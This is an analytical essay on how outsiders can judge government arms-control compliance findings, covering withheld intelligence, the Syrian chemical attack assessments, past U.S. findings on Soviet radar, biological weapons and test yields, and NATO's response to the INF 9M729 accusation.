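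The federation's explanation was that officials were using the report to justify abandoning treaties, at a time when the Trump administration had left several agreements and was hesitating over New START. One of its examples is the 2020 edition's selective treatment of the pledges that Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. The edition spends three and a half pages on these pledges and faults Russia for keeping some of the warheads it had promised to eliminate. It omits an American plan for a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, which the federation says would break the United States' own pledge.

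The complaint about evidence holds up whether or not the complaint about motives does. A reader in Brasília who completely trusted the Trump administration still could not have checked its claims about Lop Nur. The complaint about motives is harder to sustain for Chinese testing, because the Biden administration, which wanted to keep New START and extended it, also officially maintained the concern. The federation observes that independent analysts had not detected "any alarming activity". That is some evidence against large-scale testing, but little against very small underground explosions, which satellite photographs would not show.

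The U.S. government defends withholding evidence by saying that publication would expose how it was gathered. In the April 2019 edition of its compliance report, the State Department said that many compliance concerns involve "highly classified information derived from sensitive sources and methods". It added that some states hide their activities so thoroughly that the facts are difficult to establish.

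The argument for withholding evidence is serious. If the United States published an intercepted telephone call, the people on the line would change their phones or their encryption. If it published its sharpest satellite picture, every country with something to hide would learn how small an object the satellite can detect. Publishing an informant's evidence might get the informant arrested or killed. The next violation would then be harder to detect, which would also hurt third states, since they rely on American detection whether or not they are allowed to see the evidence.

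Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the hidden evidence from the argument for secrecy, because an official with a recording of a Chinese test and an official with a hunch would both say that the details are classified. The need for secrecy also varies within a report. The source of a government's information is usually more sensitive than the information itself, and the department has sometimes described the conduct at length while withholding the source, as it did in 2019 for the Russian missile that it said broke a treaty on intermediate-range weapons.

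Secrecy can also extend to decisions, where it is less clear what needs protecting. In 2023 the U.S. State Department found that China had failed to keep a November 2000 promise not to help other countries build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It named three Chinese organisations on which it had imposed missile sanctions. In the same entry it announced that future editions of its compliance report would no longer cover the promise, "based on information included in the classified Annex". The missile chapters for 2024 and 2025 contain no finding on any country. Congress still receives information on Chinese missile sales through other reports. But a foreign reader who opened only the 2025 edition could easily suppose that the problem had gone away, and one who traced it back to 2023 would learn that the reason for the omission, which may be a good one, was secret.

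### Assessments that showed more

Governments have disclosed considerably more when making accusations about a chemical attack. On 4 April 2017 a nerve agent killed more than 80 people in Khan Sheikhoun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria. On 26 April France published a national assessment, drawing on its own intelligence and on laboratory work, that blamed the Syrian government.

The French case rested mainly on chemical evidence. Sarin can be made from a common alcohol and a phosphorus compound known as DF. The reaction also produces acid, which a manufacturer can neutralise by adding hexamine, an industrial chemical. French specialists reported that samples from the site contained sarin, hexamine and a by-product called DIMP. They had found the same combination in an unexploded grenade from an attack on another town, Saraqib, in April 2013. France said that a helicopter had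 dropped the grenade and that only the Syrian government had helicopters. It inferred that the sarin in both attacks came from the same manufacturing process and that the process belonged to the government's weapons laboratories. France also reported that a Syrian Su-22 bomber had taken off from Shayrat air base that morning and carried out up to six strikes in the area.

A chemist in a neutral country could examine this argument step by step. Hexamine has many ordinary uses, so finding it proves little by itself. The comparison depends on the evidence that the Saraqib grenade came from a government helicopter, and for that the reader had to trust France. The French government published its laboratory results but not the measurements behind them. A week earlier, however, the head of the OPCW had announced that laboratories working for his organisation had found signs of sarin or a similar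 substance in samples from victims of the attack. A third state could therefore confirm the most important physical fact without relying on France, and dispute only the French conclusion about who was responsible.

The American and British papers on the attack of 21 August 2013 in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, contained less science. The British paper, released on 29 August, consisted of a letter from Jon Day, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to the Prime Minister, and a short summary of the committee's judgments. The committee thought it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, partly because it saw no credible evidence that the opposition had chemical weapons. It acknowledged that it did not have high confidence about why the government would have mounted so large an attack at that moment. The paper presented mostly judgment and reasoning and did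 not disclose the underlying intelligence.

A White House paper of 30 August gave more detail. It said that Syrian chemical weapons personnel had been working near Adra, a Damascus suburb, in the three days before the attack. It also said that satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack appeared on social media, and that the United States had intercepted communications involving a senior Syrian official. American officials did not release the recordings or the satellite data, citing the need to protect sources and methods. The paper also referred to about a hundred videos of the victims, many of them publicly available online. On the scale, the paper is mainly described conduct, with unusually specific times and places, and some public sources.

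Because both allies had published their assessments, readers could compare them. The Americans put the number of dead at 1,429 and the British at 350 or more, and neither government showed how it had counted. Both figures could be true, since the British one is a minimum, but the gap between them showed that the count was much less certain than a figure like 1,429 suggests.

These disclosures were easier to make than one about Lop Nur would be, because a chemical attack leaves physical evidence where people other than the accuser can reach it. Doctors treat the victims, residents film them, and soil and blood keep traces that any competent laboratory can analyse by well-known methods. Publishing the results reveals little about a country's intelligence service except that someone gave it a sample. If China set off a very small nuclear explosion in a sealed chamber under its own desert, any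 residue would stay in Chinese hands. Other countries would have only what a spy or an intercept could supply and, perhaps, faint vibrations.

The other circumstance was urgency. In August 2013 Britain and the United States were considering air strikes, and their governments needed support within days from people without security clearances. The British paper came out on the morning of a parliamentary debate about military action. In 2017 France was answering Syrian and Russian denials soon after American missiles had hit Shayrat. An annual compliance report has no such deadline. By law it must satisfy congressional committees, whose members can see the annexes, so there is little pressure to disclose secrets to persuade foreigners. The White House paper revealed to Damascus that the United States had been listening to a senior official, which shows that an administration will disclose some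 secrets when it has to.

A government seeking support for military action has a strong incentive to release its best evidence and withhold the doubtful parts, so what it publishes may not be candid. Disclosure can also fail to persuade. The House of Commons rejected the British motion by 285 votes to 272 on the day the intelligence paper appeared.

Physical evidence also influences the American compliance reports. Rosa Hernández and Quinn report that in 2022 the department accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme and of having used chemical weapons twice, against the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories had tested samples from both cases and confirmed the type of poison, though not who had used it. The claim that Russia still maintains a secret programme is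 harder for an outsider to check, because the poisonings are evidence that somebody had the agent, but not of where it was made or how much is left.

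## How accurate past findings proved

Outsiders can now check some of the oldest American findings, because Soviet and Russian officials eventually admitted things they had denied. In the first report of the series, Reagan (1984), the president told Congress, at its request, how well Moscow was keeping its arms control agreements. He raised seven issues and was more certain about some than others. He said the Soviet Union had "repeatedly violated" the bans on biological and toxin weapons, that a new radar was "almost certainly" illegal, and that some nuclear tests were a "likely violation" of an agreed limit on their size. The other four issues were inadequate notice of a military exercise in 1981, the encryption of missile test data, and two types of long-range missile.

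For each issue, the public text stated the obligation and the finding but gave almost no evidence for the finding. Acres (1984), in *Soviet violations broader than told*, cited people familiar with the report as saying that the administration had much stronger evidence than it was presenting. Readers outside the government could not test that claim.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. A radar that warns of incoming missiles can also help shoot them down, so the treaty confined large early-warning radars to the edges of each country and required them to face outward. The Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and it faced inward.

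Reagan found that the radar "almost certainly constitutes a violation", because of its location, orientation and capability. He published no photographs, but the building was enormous, and any country with a good satellite could see which way it faced. The remaining doubt was about its purpose. The treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere, and Moscow said that this was one of them. Soviet officials also complained, in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), that the United States had put a new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside its own territory. Even if that complaint was fair, it did not make the Siberian radar legal.

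At least one Soviet official privately agreed with the Americans. Vitaly Katayev wrote in a note of 24 December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He explained that its antenna faced the country's interior to cover the direction from which missiles might come. He added that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about tracking objects in space.

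By August 1988 American officials had dropped "almost" from their finding and called the radar a "significant violation of a central element" of the treaty, in a statement that FAS (1988) reproduces. Soviet construction stopped that October. A year later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the station was an "open violation" and that the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. A third state that had given much weight to Moscow's repeated denials would have been wrong about the radar the whole time.

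### The Soviet biological programme

In a single finding on biological and chemical weapons, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The first accusation turned out to be true, but researchers still dispute the second.

The 1984 text named no laboratory or agent in support of the first accusation. The best-known public clue was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which American officials blamed on a military facility. Some scientists doubted this. According to the National Security Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson became more sceptical after an American professor who had been living in the city said he had noticed nothing extraordinary. Others pointed out that even a laboratory leak could have come from defensive research,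 which the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

People inside the Soviet biological weapons programme provided proof of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the whole organisation, defected in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in early 1992, according to FAS. He also admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

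*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992), an article for the US government's information service, reports that Russian officials confirmed the biological weapons programme to American and British negotiators in September 1992. The State Department's spokesman pointed out that the United States had been reporting it every year since 1984. But the officials admitted they did not know the full state of affairs, and one was unsure whether the Russians in the room knew everything that had happened over 20 years. The finding was right about the programme's existence but gave outsiders no information about its size.

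The sceptical scientists had not been unreasonable, since the public evidence was thin.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it in the meantime. Reagan called the evidence on Soviet tests "ambiguous" but judged that a number of them were a "likely violation", without publishing estimates of their size.

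Much of the underlying evidence was available to others, because a large underground explosion shakes the ground and seismic stations around the world record it. From the size of the waves, seismologists calculate a magnitude, *m*. They then convert it into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons, using a formula of this kind:

*m* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + site correction

American analysts had worked out *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains why results from Nevada don't apply well to Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet test site was. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same explosion registers 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan.

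Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference of 0.35 units has a large effect on the yield estimate. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, put *B* at about 0.79 for the Soviet site. At that value, the difference multiplies the apparent yield by 10^(0.35/0.79), or about 2.8. Analysts who made no correction would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at more than 400 kilotons.

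American officials had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the deep rock is also cold, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that an Air Force scientific panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977, but chose a value about half as large as the data suggested to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With only half the correction, a 150-kiloton test still looks like about 250 kilotons. Erring towards suspicion is sensible in a system meant to raise the alarm, but much less so when the estimates are the basis for a public accusation.

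The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the government increased the correction several times over the following decade. By 1988, only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. Random error alone could explain these, since about half the tests of a country testing exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it. The same methods put roughly as many American tests above the limit. The office concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

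The office also thought the government was understating what seismology could do. Officials spoke of a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that the true yield of a test measured at 150 kilotons has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 75 and 300. The office put the achievable factor at about 1.5 if analysts combined several kinds of seismic wave, and at 1.3 if they could also calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known size. A country that cheated could not rely on the uncertainty either, because the error might make an illegal test look larger instead of smaller.

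The critics were not independent of one another. Van der Vink had directed the office's study and Sykes had sat on its advisory panel, while Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a complete test ban. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) is therefore valuable, because the committee had access to classified estimates. The committee ruled out any major violation and said that the record fitted either full compliance or "a few slight violations", whose military purpose it doubted. Sykes's later estimates put five tests above the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons. He considered them all consistent with compliance but could not exclude a breach of 10 per cent or less. The two countries had agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

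The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow. It noted that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. The Alaskan explosion is evidence against the claim that the correction was invented, since the United States knew that explosion's true yield. A correction half the proper size would also produce roughly this apparent return to cheating. In 1984, the year of Reagan's first report, Sykes and Cifuentes confirmed a large difference between the two sites in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*.

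The administration nevertheless kept its finding. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the evidence had become stronger. According to van der Vink and Paine, when asked to explain, he justified calling violations likely by saying that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation. In 1990 the first Bush administration weakened the finding but did not withdraw it, dropping "likely" and writing instead that "past evidence suggested" breaches.

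In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union also each measured one of the other's nuclear tests on site. American instruments measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal. It probably was, since a reading slightly over the limit does not prove a breach, but American officials had made less allowance for similar readings of Soviet tests.

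### Yellow rain

Refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft releasing a coloured substance, most often yellow, that fell like rain and made people ill. In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with fungal poisons (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). American officials published much more evidence for this accusation than for the Soviet biological programme. They listed about 400 alleged attacks and described samples of the yellow material and laboratory reports that some contained trichothecenes, a type of fungal poison.

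The samples soon cast doubt on the accusation. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how a British defence scientist examined one under a microscope in January 1982 and saw mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added pollen to help the body retain the poison. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, which would be strange in a factory-made weapon. In 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists in Thailand watched wild honeybees, flying too high to be easily seen, shower an acre or more with yellow droppings. Some refugees who had reported attacks identified bee droppings as the poison.

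Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain*, judged instead that attacks with lethal chemicals or toxins had taken place and that similar symptoms in the three countries pointed to a Soviet link. They read 8,529 pages of declassified documents and interviewed 48 people, then sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, scored each for reliability, and compared it with rival explanations. They argued that bees could not account for the poison that laboratories reported in 26 of the 146 people tested, or for the reports from Afghanistan, where no such bee flights are known.

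Their scores were matters of judgment, though, and they acknowledged that poor sampling and a lack of controls made it impossible to be certain that attacks explained the laboratory results. They could not identify the agent or its source. Even if they are right, their conclusion falls well short of the 1984 finding, which named toxins and blamed Moscow. The samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, according to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) by ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history.

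### Cuba and Iraq

In its 2005 compliance report, the U.S. State Department maintained that Cuba had at least a limited effort to develop biological weapons, but noted that the intelligence agencies were unsure whether one existed. In the 2010 edition, it said that the available information did not show Cuba doing anything the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. The department later explained that this edition mainly covered January 2004 to December 2008, so the new finding did not strictly retract the old one, since Cuba could have had a small programme and closed it. But no inspection or confession prompted the change, and a foreign reader could see only that the department had become less suspicious.

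The claims about Iraq came in speeches and special papers rather than in a compliance report. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, played intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council, showed satellite photographs, and described mobile biological laboratories based on defectors' accounts. He disclosed far more than Reagan had in 1984, but the central claims were false. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found old leftover munitions but no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

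International inspectors had cast doubt on part of the case against Iraq before the war. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He also said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium rather than making rockets. The fact that the British and American governments agreed with each other had added little to the case, because they shared much of their intelligence.

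### What separates the good findings from the bad

| Published judgment | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984 | Confirmed | Soviet admission in 1989 |
| Soviet biological programme, 1984 | Confirmed | Defectors and Russian admissions |
| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons, 1984 | Undermined | Better seismic estimates, though slight breaches remain possible |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–2003 | Undermined | Searches after the invasion |
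| Cuban biological weapons, 2005 | Undermined | The State Department's own later finding, with no outside check |
| Toxin attacks in Asia, 1984 | Unresolved | Conflicting studies and lost samples |

The radar case suggests that governments judge things a satellite can photograph more accurately than hidden intentions or disputed calibrations. This is partly true, but the finding about the Soviet laboratories was right even though the work there was hidden. In Iraq, Powell's photographs showed real buildings and vehicles, and he was still wrong about what they were for. Photographs would not have settled the dispute over a Russian cruise missile either, because Moscow eventually admitted that the missile existed but not that it could fly far enough to break a treaty.

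The number of other explanations that fit the publicly visible evidence is a better guide to a finding's accuracy. Few innocent purposes could explain a huge radar deep inside Siberia that faced inward. By contrast, a strong seismic signal could mean a large bomb or cold rock, and a yellow spot could be a poison or a bee dropping. This guide requires visible evidence, so it could not have helped an outsider assess the Soviet biological programme in 1984.

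How much a government disclosed does not predict whether it was right. Powell was wrong despite showing a great deal, and Reagan was right about Soviet biological weapons although he showed almost nothing. Disclosure did help outsiders find mistakes. Seismologists with their own recordings could challenge the yield finding while the administration was still making it, and laboratories found pollen within months of Haig's speech because they had samples. For Cuba, outsiders had to wait until the department revised its finding.

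### Why the table is not a hit rate

Two confirmed cases out of six are too skewed a sample to show how often American reports are right, because these are famous cases, and people argue more about findings that look doubtful than about routine ones. *NSDD 161*, a White House directive from Reagan's presidency, contains judgments on nineteen separate Soviet compliance issues, most of which never became public controversies. Counting every edition would not help either, because a claim repeated in several reports is still one claim. Reagan's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* lists four earlier reports by his administration between January 1984 and March 1987.

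Some findings are also more likely to be resolved than others. A guilty government can settle the matter by confessing, as Moscow did after a change of leadership, but an innocent government can't settle it with a denial, because a guilty one could say the same. It took an invasion and more than a year of searching to establish that Iraq had no stockpiles. True accusations about secret programmes may therefore be easier to settle than false ones, in which case a score based on resolved cases would overstate the accuracy of findings. The attention paid to famous mistakes would make the score too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

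The table also leaves out violations that nobody reported. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, nine years before Reagan's first report, so the series contains no findings from those years on the Soviet programme to score. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much larger than Western governments had believed. The public learned of Syria's secret reactor only after Israel bombed it. Findings that appear only in the classified annexes are missing too.

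## How allies and Russia responded to the INF findings

In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and over the next five years the other NATO governments had to decide whether to believe the accusation. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. NATO's European members were third states, although the treaty abolished Soviet missiles that had threatened them directly. Each side inspected the other's missile sites until the treaty's inspection provisions expired in 2001. After that each side relied on its own intelligence, and a defence ministry in Warsaw or The Hague relied largely on what the two sides chose to tell it.

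### A finding without a missile

The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the Obama administration began mentioning it to members of Congress in late 2011. American officials raised it with Moscow in May 2013 and with NATO allies in January 2014. The compliance report did not include an accusation against Russia over this activity until July 2014. If the American account is right, anyone who took the lack of an accusation in earlier editions as a sign that Russia was complying was wrong for years.

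In 2014, the State Department found that Russia had broken its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the treaty. It did not name the missile or cite any evidence, so the finding was a bare judgment, the lowest level on the disclosure scale. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the charge unsupported. NATO leaders, meeting in Wales that September, urged Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance" but did not accuse it of a breach. ECFR's *Russia, Germany, and the INF* criticized European allies for staying out of the debate. The German government did not comment.

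The next two editions of the U.S. compliance report added only that the missile met the INF Treaty's definition of a banned missile, so every missile and launcher of that type was illegal. In late 2016 the United States called the first meeting since 2003 of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, but the two sides made no progress.

The department's 2017 and 2018 editions described the kinds of information that American officials had given Russia privately. By 2018, the list included the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, Russia's internal designation for the launcher vehicle, and the missile's test history, with coordinates.

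Russia therefore knew much more about the American case than third states did. Protecting sources is a weaker reason for secrecy when the accused state already has the details. Washington may also have worried that the coordinates would teach China something about what American sensors detect, or thought a quiet approach more likely to bring Russia back into compliance. Still, a country with its own archive of satellite photographs could have used the coordinates to look for the tests itself.

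### Naming the 9M729

CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, a US National Security Council official, identified the missile as the Novator 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017. Russia had until then denied that any such missile existed. It later acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but insisted that its range was legal.

Accounts differ on when Russia changed its position. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019), a British parliamentary inquiry, puts the change soon after Ford's speech. CDU/CSU's *FAQ INF Vertrag* (2019), a briefing by Germany's main governing parties, says that Russia rejected the suspicion until spring 2018 and changed its position when the Americans confronted it with further technical details. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But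 Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) says the first public acknowledgement apparently came in a briefing by the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, on 26 November 2018. In all three accounts, Russia changed its position only after the United States had disclosed more. The British committee took this as proof that publishing intelligence works. It worked only in part, because Russia's admission confirmed that American intelligence had found a real missile but not that the missile had a range banned by the treaty.

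In late November 2018, Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, set out the case about the missile's range. The INF Treaty let a country test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put that missile on ships or aircraft. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia exploited this exception by flying the 9M729 "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then under 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could appear legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a mobile launcher.

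This account depends on the long and short flights having used the same missile. If the long flights were of a naval missile and the short ones of a different, army missile, Russia broke no rule. Coats said that Russia was developing other, permitted cruise missiles at the same site and probably expected them to provide cover, so an outside observer could have confused the two. He did not publish flight data, photographs or dates that would let a reader rule this out. He said that Russia refused to answer questions about the long flights, even after receiving detailed information about them. An innocent government could have resolved the question by identifying the missile, though it might have been reluctant to discuss a secret naval weapon.

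The compliance report was late with these details. The U.S. State Department issued a short edition in April 2019, while the American withdrawal was pending, and its table of contents has no INF chapter. The full edition appeared on 22 August, twenty days after the treaty ended. Bugos reports that it repeated much of Coats's account and added Russia's earlier attempts to leave the treaty as context.

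### What moved the allies

NATO's public position hardened in stages, each preceded by American briefings. The table draws on the British committee's chronology and an analysis by SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin.

| Date | NATO's public position | What the United States had recently disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Russia should preserve the treaty through full compliance | Private consultations since January and the bare finding in July |
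| December 2017 | A Russian missile raises serious concerns | A briefing by Defense Secretary James Mattis and the missile's name |
| July 2018 | A violation is "the most plausible assessment" unless Russia gives a credible answer | The 2018 compliance report, with its list of what Russia had been told |
| December 2018 | Russia has violated the treaty | New findings that Mattis presented in October, then Coats's public account |

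Coats also planned to meet NATO defence and intelligence officials in Brussels around the time of his public statement, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. On 4 December, NATO foreign ministers declared that the allies had "concluded" the 9M729 violated the treaty. They strongly supported the American finding and said the United States had always complied, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*.

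The secret briefings probably did more to persuade governments than anything the State Department published. The British committee, relying on evidence from the Foreign Office, called the private sharing of American intelligence "decisive". Germany's governing parties wrote that Washington had raised its suspicion early within NATO and supported it credibly. Countries outside the alliance could see that the briefings had persuaded allied governments, but could not see what the briefings contained.

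The Netherlands did more than endorse the American conclusion. On 27 November 2018, a week before the NATO statement, its foreign and defence ministers told parliament that it could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the missile and was introducing it, according to The Moscow Times's (2018) translation of their letter. The original, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), gives the missile's range as more than 500 kilometres and says that intelligence "now" confirms the breach. The word "now" suggests that the Dutch had waited for evidence they found sufficient. They published none of that evidence, however, and "independently" could mean that they collected their own intelligence or only that their analysts studied material from allies.

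Germany was less specific about how it knew. Kuehn's *Stellungnahme*, a submission to the German parliament, quotes Chancellor Angela Merkel as saying on 20 November 2018 that "we know" Russia had not been complying for some time. When opposition members later asked how the government knew this, it said it had studied the facts "carefully, critically" over a long period and in close exchange with the United States and other allies. It refused to say more because disclosure might expose its cooperation with foreign intelligence services.

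Opposition members raised the matter again in 2024, asking whether the case rested solely on information held by Washington and whether Washington had shown its evidence only to selected friendly governments. The government's reply, printed in the Bundestag's *Der INF-Vertrag, die Stationierung von US-Mittelstreckenraketen in Deutschland* (2024), referred them to its earlier answers. Intelligence services are normally obliged to protect a partner's secrets, but this meant that an ally's endorsement was subject to the same secrecy as the original finding, and a third state could not tell whether Germany had checked the American evidence or simply received it.

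NATO directed its public requests for more information to Moscow, while pressure on Washington to show its evidence came mainly from parliaments and researchers. In May 2018 the European Leadership Network (2018), a London think tank, still wrote that Russia had "allegedly" breached the treaty, citing a lack of public evidence. The British committee was convinced of Russia's guilt but wanted its government to press the United States to present the proof at the United Nations, as American diplomats had done with photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Its condition was that publication must not compromise sources and methods.

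### Did the allies believe it, or close ranks?

NATO's support would be weak evidence if the allies had endorsed the finding mainly to avoid a quarrel with Washington. SWP's analysts suspected something similar. They wrote that the United States disclosed its sources only selectively, and that the allies' expressions of solidarity did not suggest that they had significant findings of their own. They cited Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq as a warning about relying on human sources. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Merkel's party, argued instead that the allies would hardly have stood by the accusation unless they had seen conclusive evidence.

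The foundation's argument assumes what it needs to prove, since governments sometimes support an ally on inconclusive evidence. NATO also works by consensus, so a joint statement shows that no member objected strongly enough to block it, but not that every member had reached its own judgment. Many members have few means of tracking missile tests in Russia. The 29 governments behind the December statement may have relied on only a handful of separate assessments, and perhaps on a single body of raw intelligence.

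NATO's position hardened slowly, which is better evidence that the allies were persuaded. Governments acting only out of loyalty could have endorsed the finding in 2014, when the Obama administration first published it and relations with Russia were already bad because of Ukraine. The allies waited more than four years, and in July 2018 they still made their judgment conditional on Russia's failure to give a credible answer.

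The reason for the last step is less clear. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. This surprised the allies, and the British government had not known the substance of the announcement in advance. Six weeks later NATO dropped its condition. By then the allies had received new intelligence from Mattis, but disagreeing publicly with Washington had also become much more damaging. Nobody outside the briefings can tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

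Loyalty to the United States explains the allies' support for withdrawal much better than it explains their belief in the violation. In July 2018 they unanimously called the treaty fundamental to European security and said it must be preserved. Germany obtained a two-month delay before the Americans gave notice, and in the letter that confirmed the breach, the Dutch ministers promised to keep working to save the treaty. When the United States gave notice on 1 February 2019, NATO fully supported the decision. American policy had changed since July, but nothing new about the missile made leaving the treaty wiser. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that NATO had followed Washington to avoid appearing to be in conflict with it, although the federation thought Russia probably had been violating the treaty.

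The Dutch and German governments wanted to keep the treaty, and a finding that Russia had violated it made that harder. A neutral country could therefore reasonably give some weight to their agreement with the finding, and the most weight to the Dutch statement, because the Dutch government claimed a basis for it other than trust in the Americans. It could give very little weight to NATO's support for leaving the treaty as evidence of what Russia had done.

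### Russia's answers

In his November 2018 briefing, Ryabkov called the American claims fabrications. He described the 9M729 as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a Russian short-range system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on 18 September 2017, and that it flew less than 480 kilometres. Ryabkov made more details public about that flight than Coats did about any of the longer ones.

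A single flight could not settle the matter because of how the treaty measured range. It defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance its owner had tested it to, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Engineers could shorten a test flight by loading less fuel or ending it early, so the 480-kilometre flight was relevant only if outsiders could confirm that the missile had flown with full tanks.

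For years Russia had also answered the accusation by demanding specifics. Coats said it did so to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Ryabkov accused the Americans of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles. Both motives are plausible, and an outsider can learn little from the demands, because an innocent government would also need to know which missile the charge concerned before it could rebut it. Russia's earlier denial that the missile existed hurt its credibility more, because Russia had to abandon it.

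At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In exchange, the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Richter (2019) reports that Russian delegates conceded that Russia had offered this openness too late, and that Germany's foreign minister tried without success to get both sides to give way.

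Eight days after Geneva, Russia held a display anyway, for foreign military attachés and journalists. It showed the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, legal missile, the 9M728, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, also found it inadequate, according to DW's *Germany* (2019). The critics had a good technical reason, since nobody can see from outside a canister how much fuel a missile carries or how efficiently its engine burns it. American intelligence officials also believed that the equipment displayed was not a real 9M729, according to a news report that the British committee cites.

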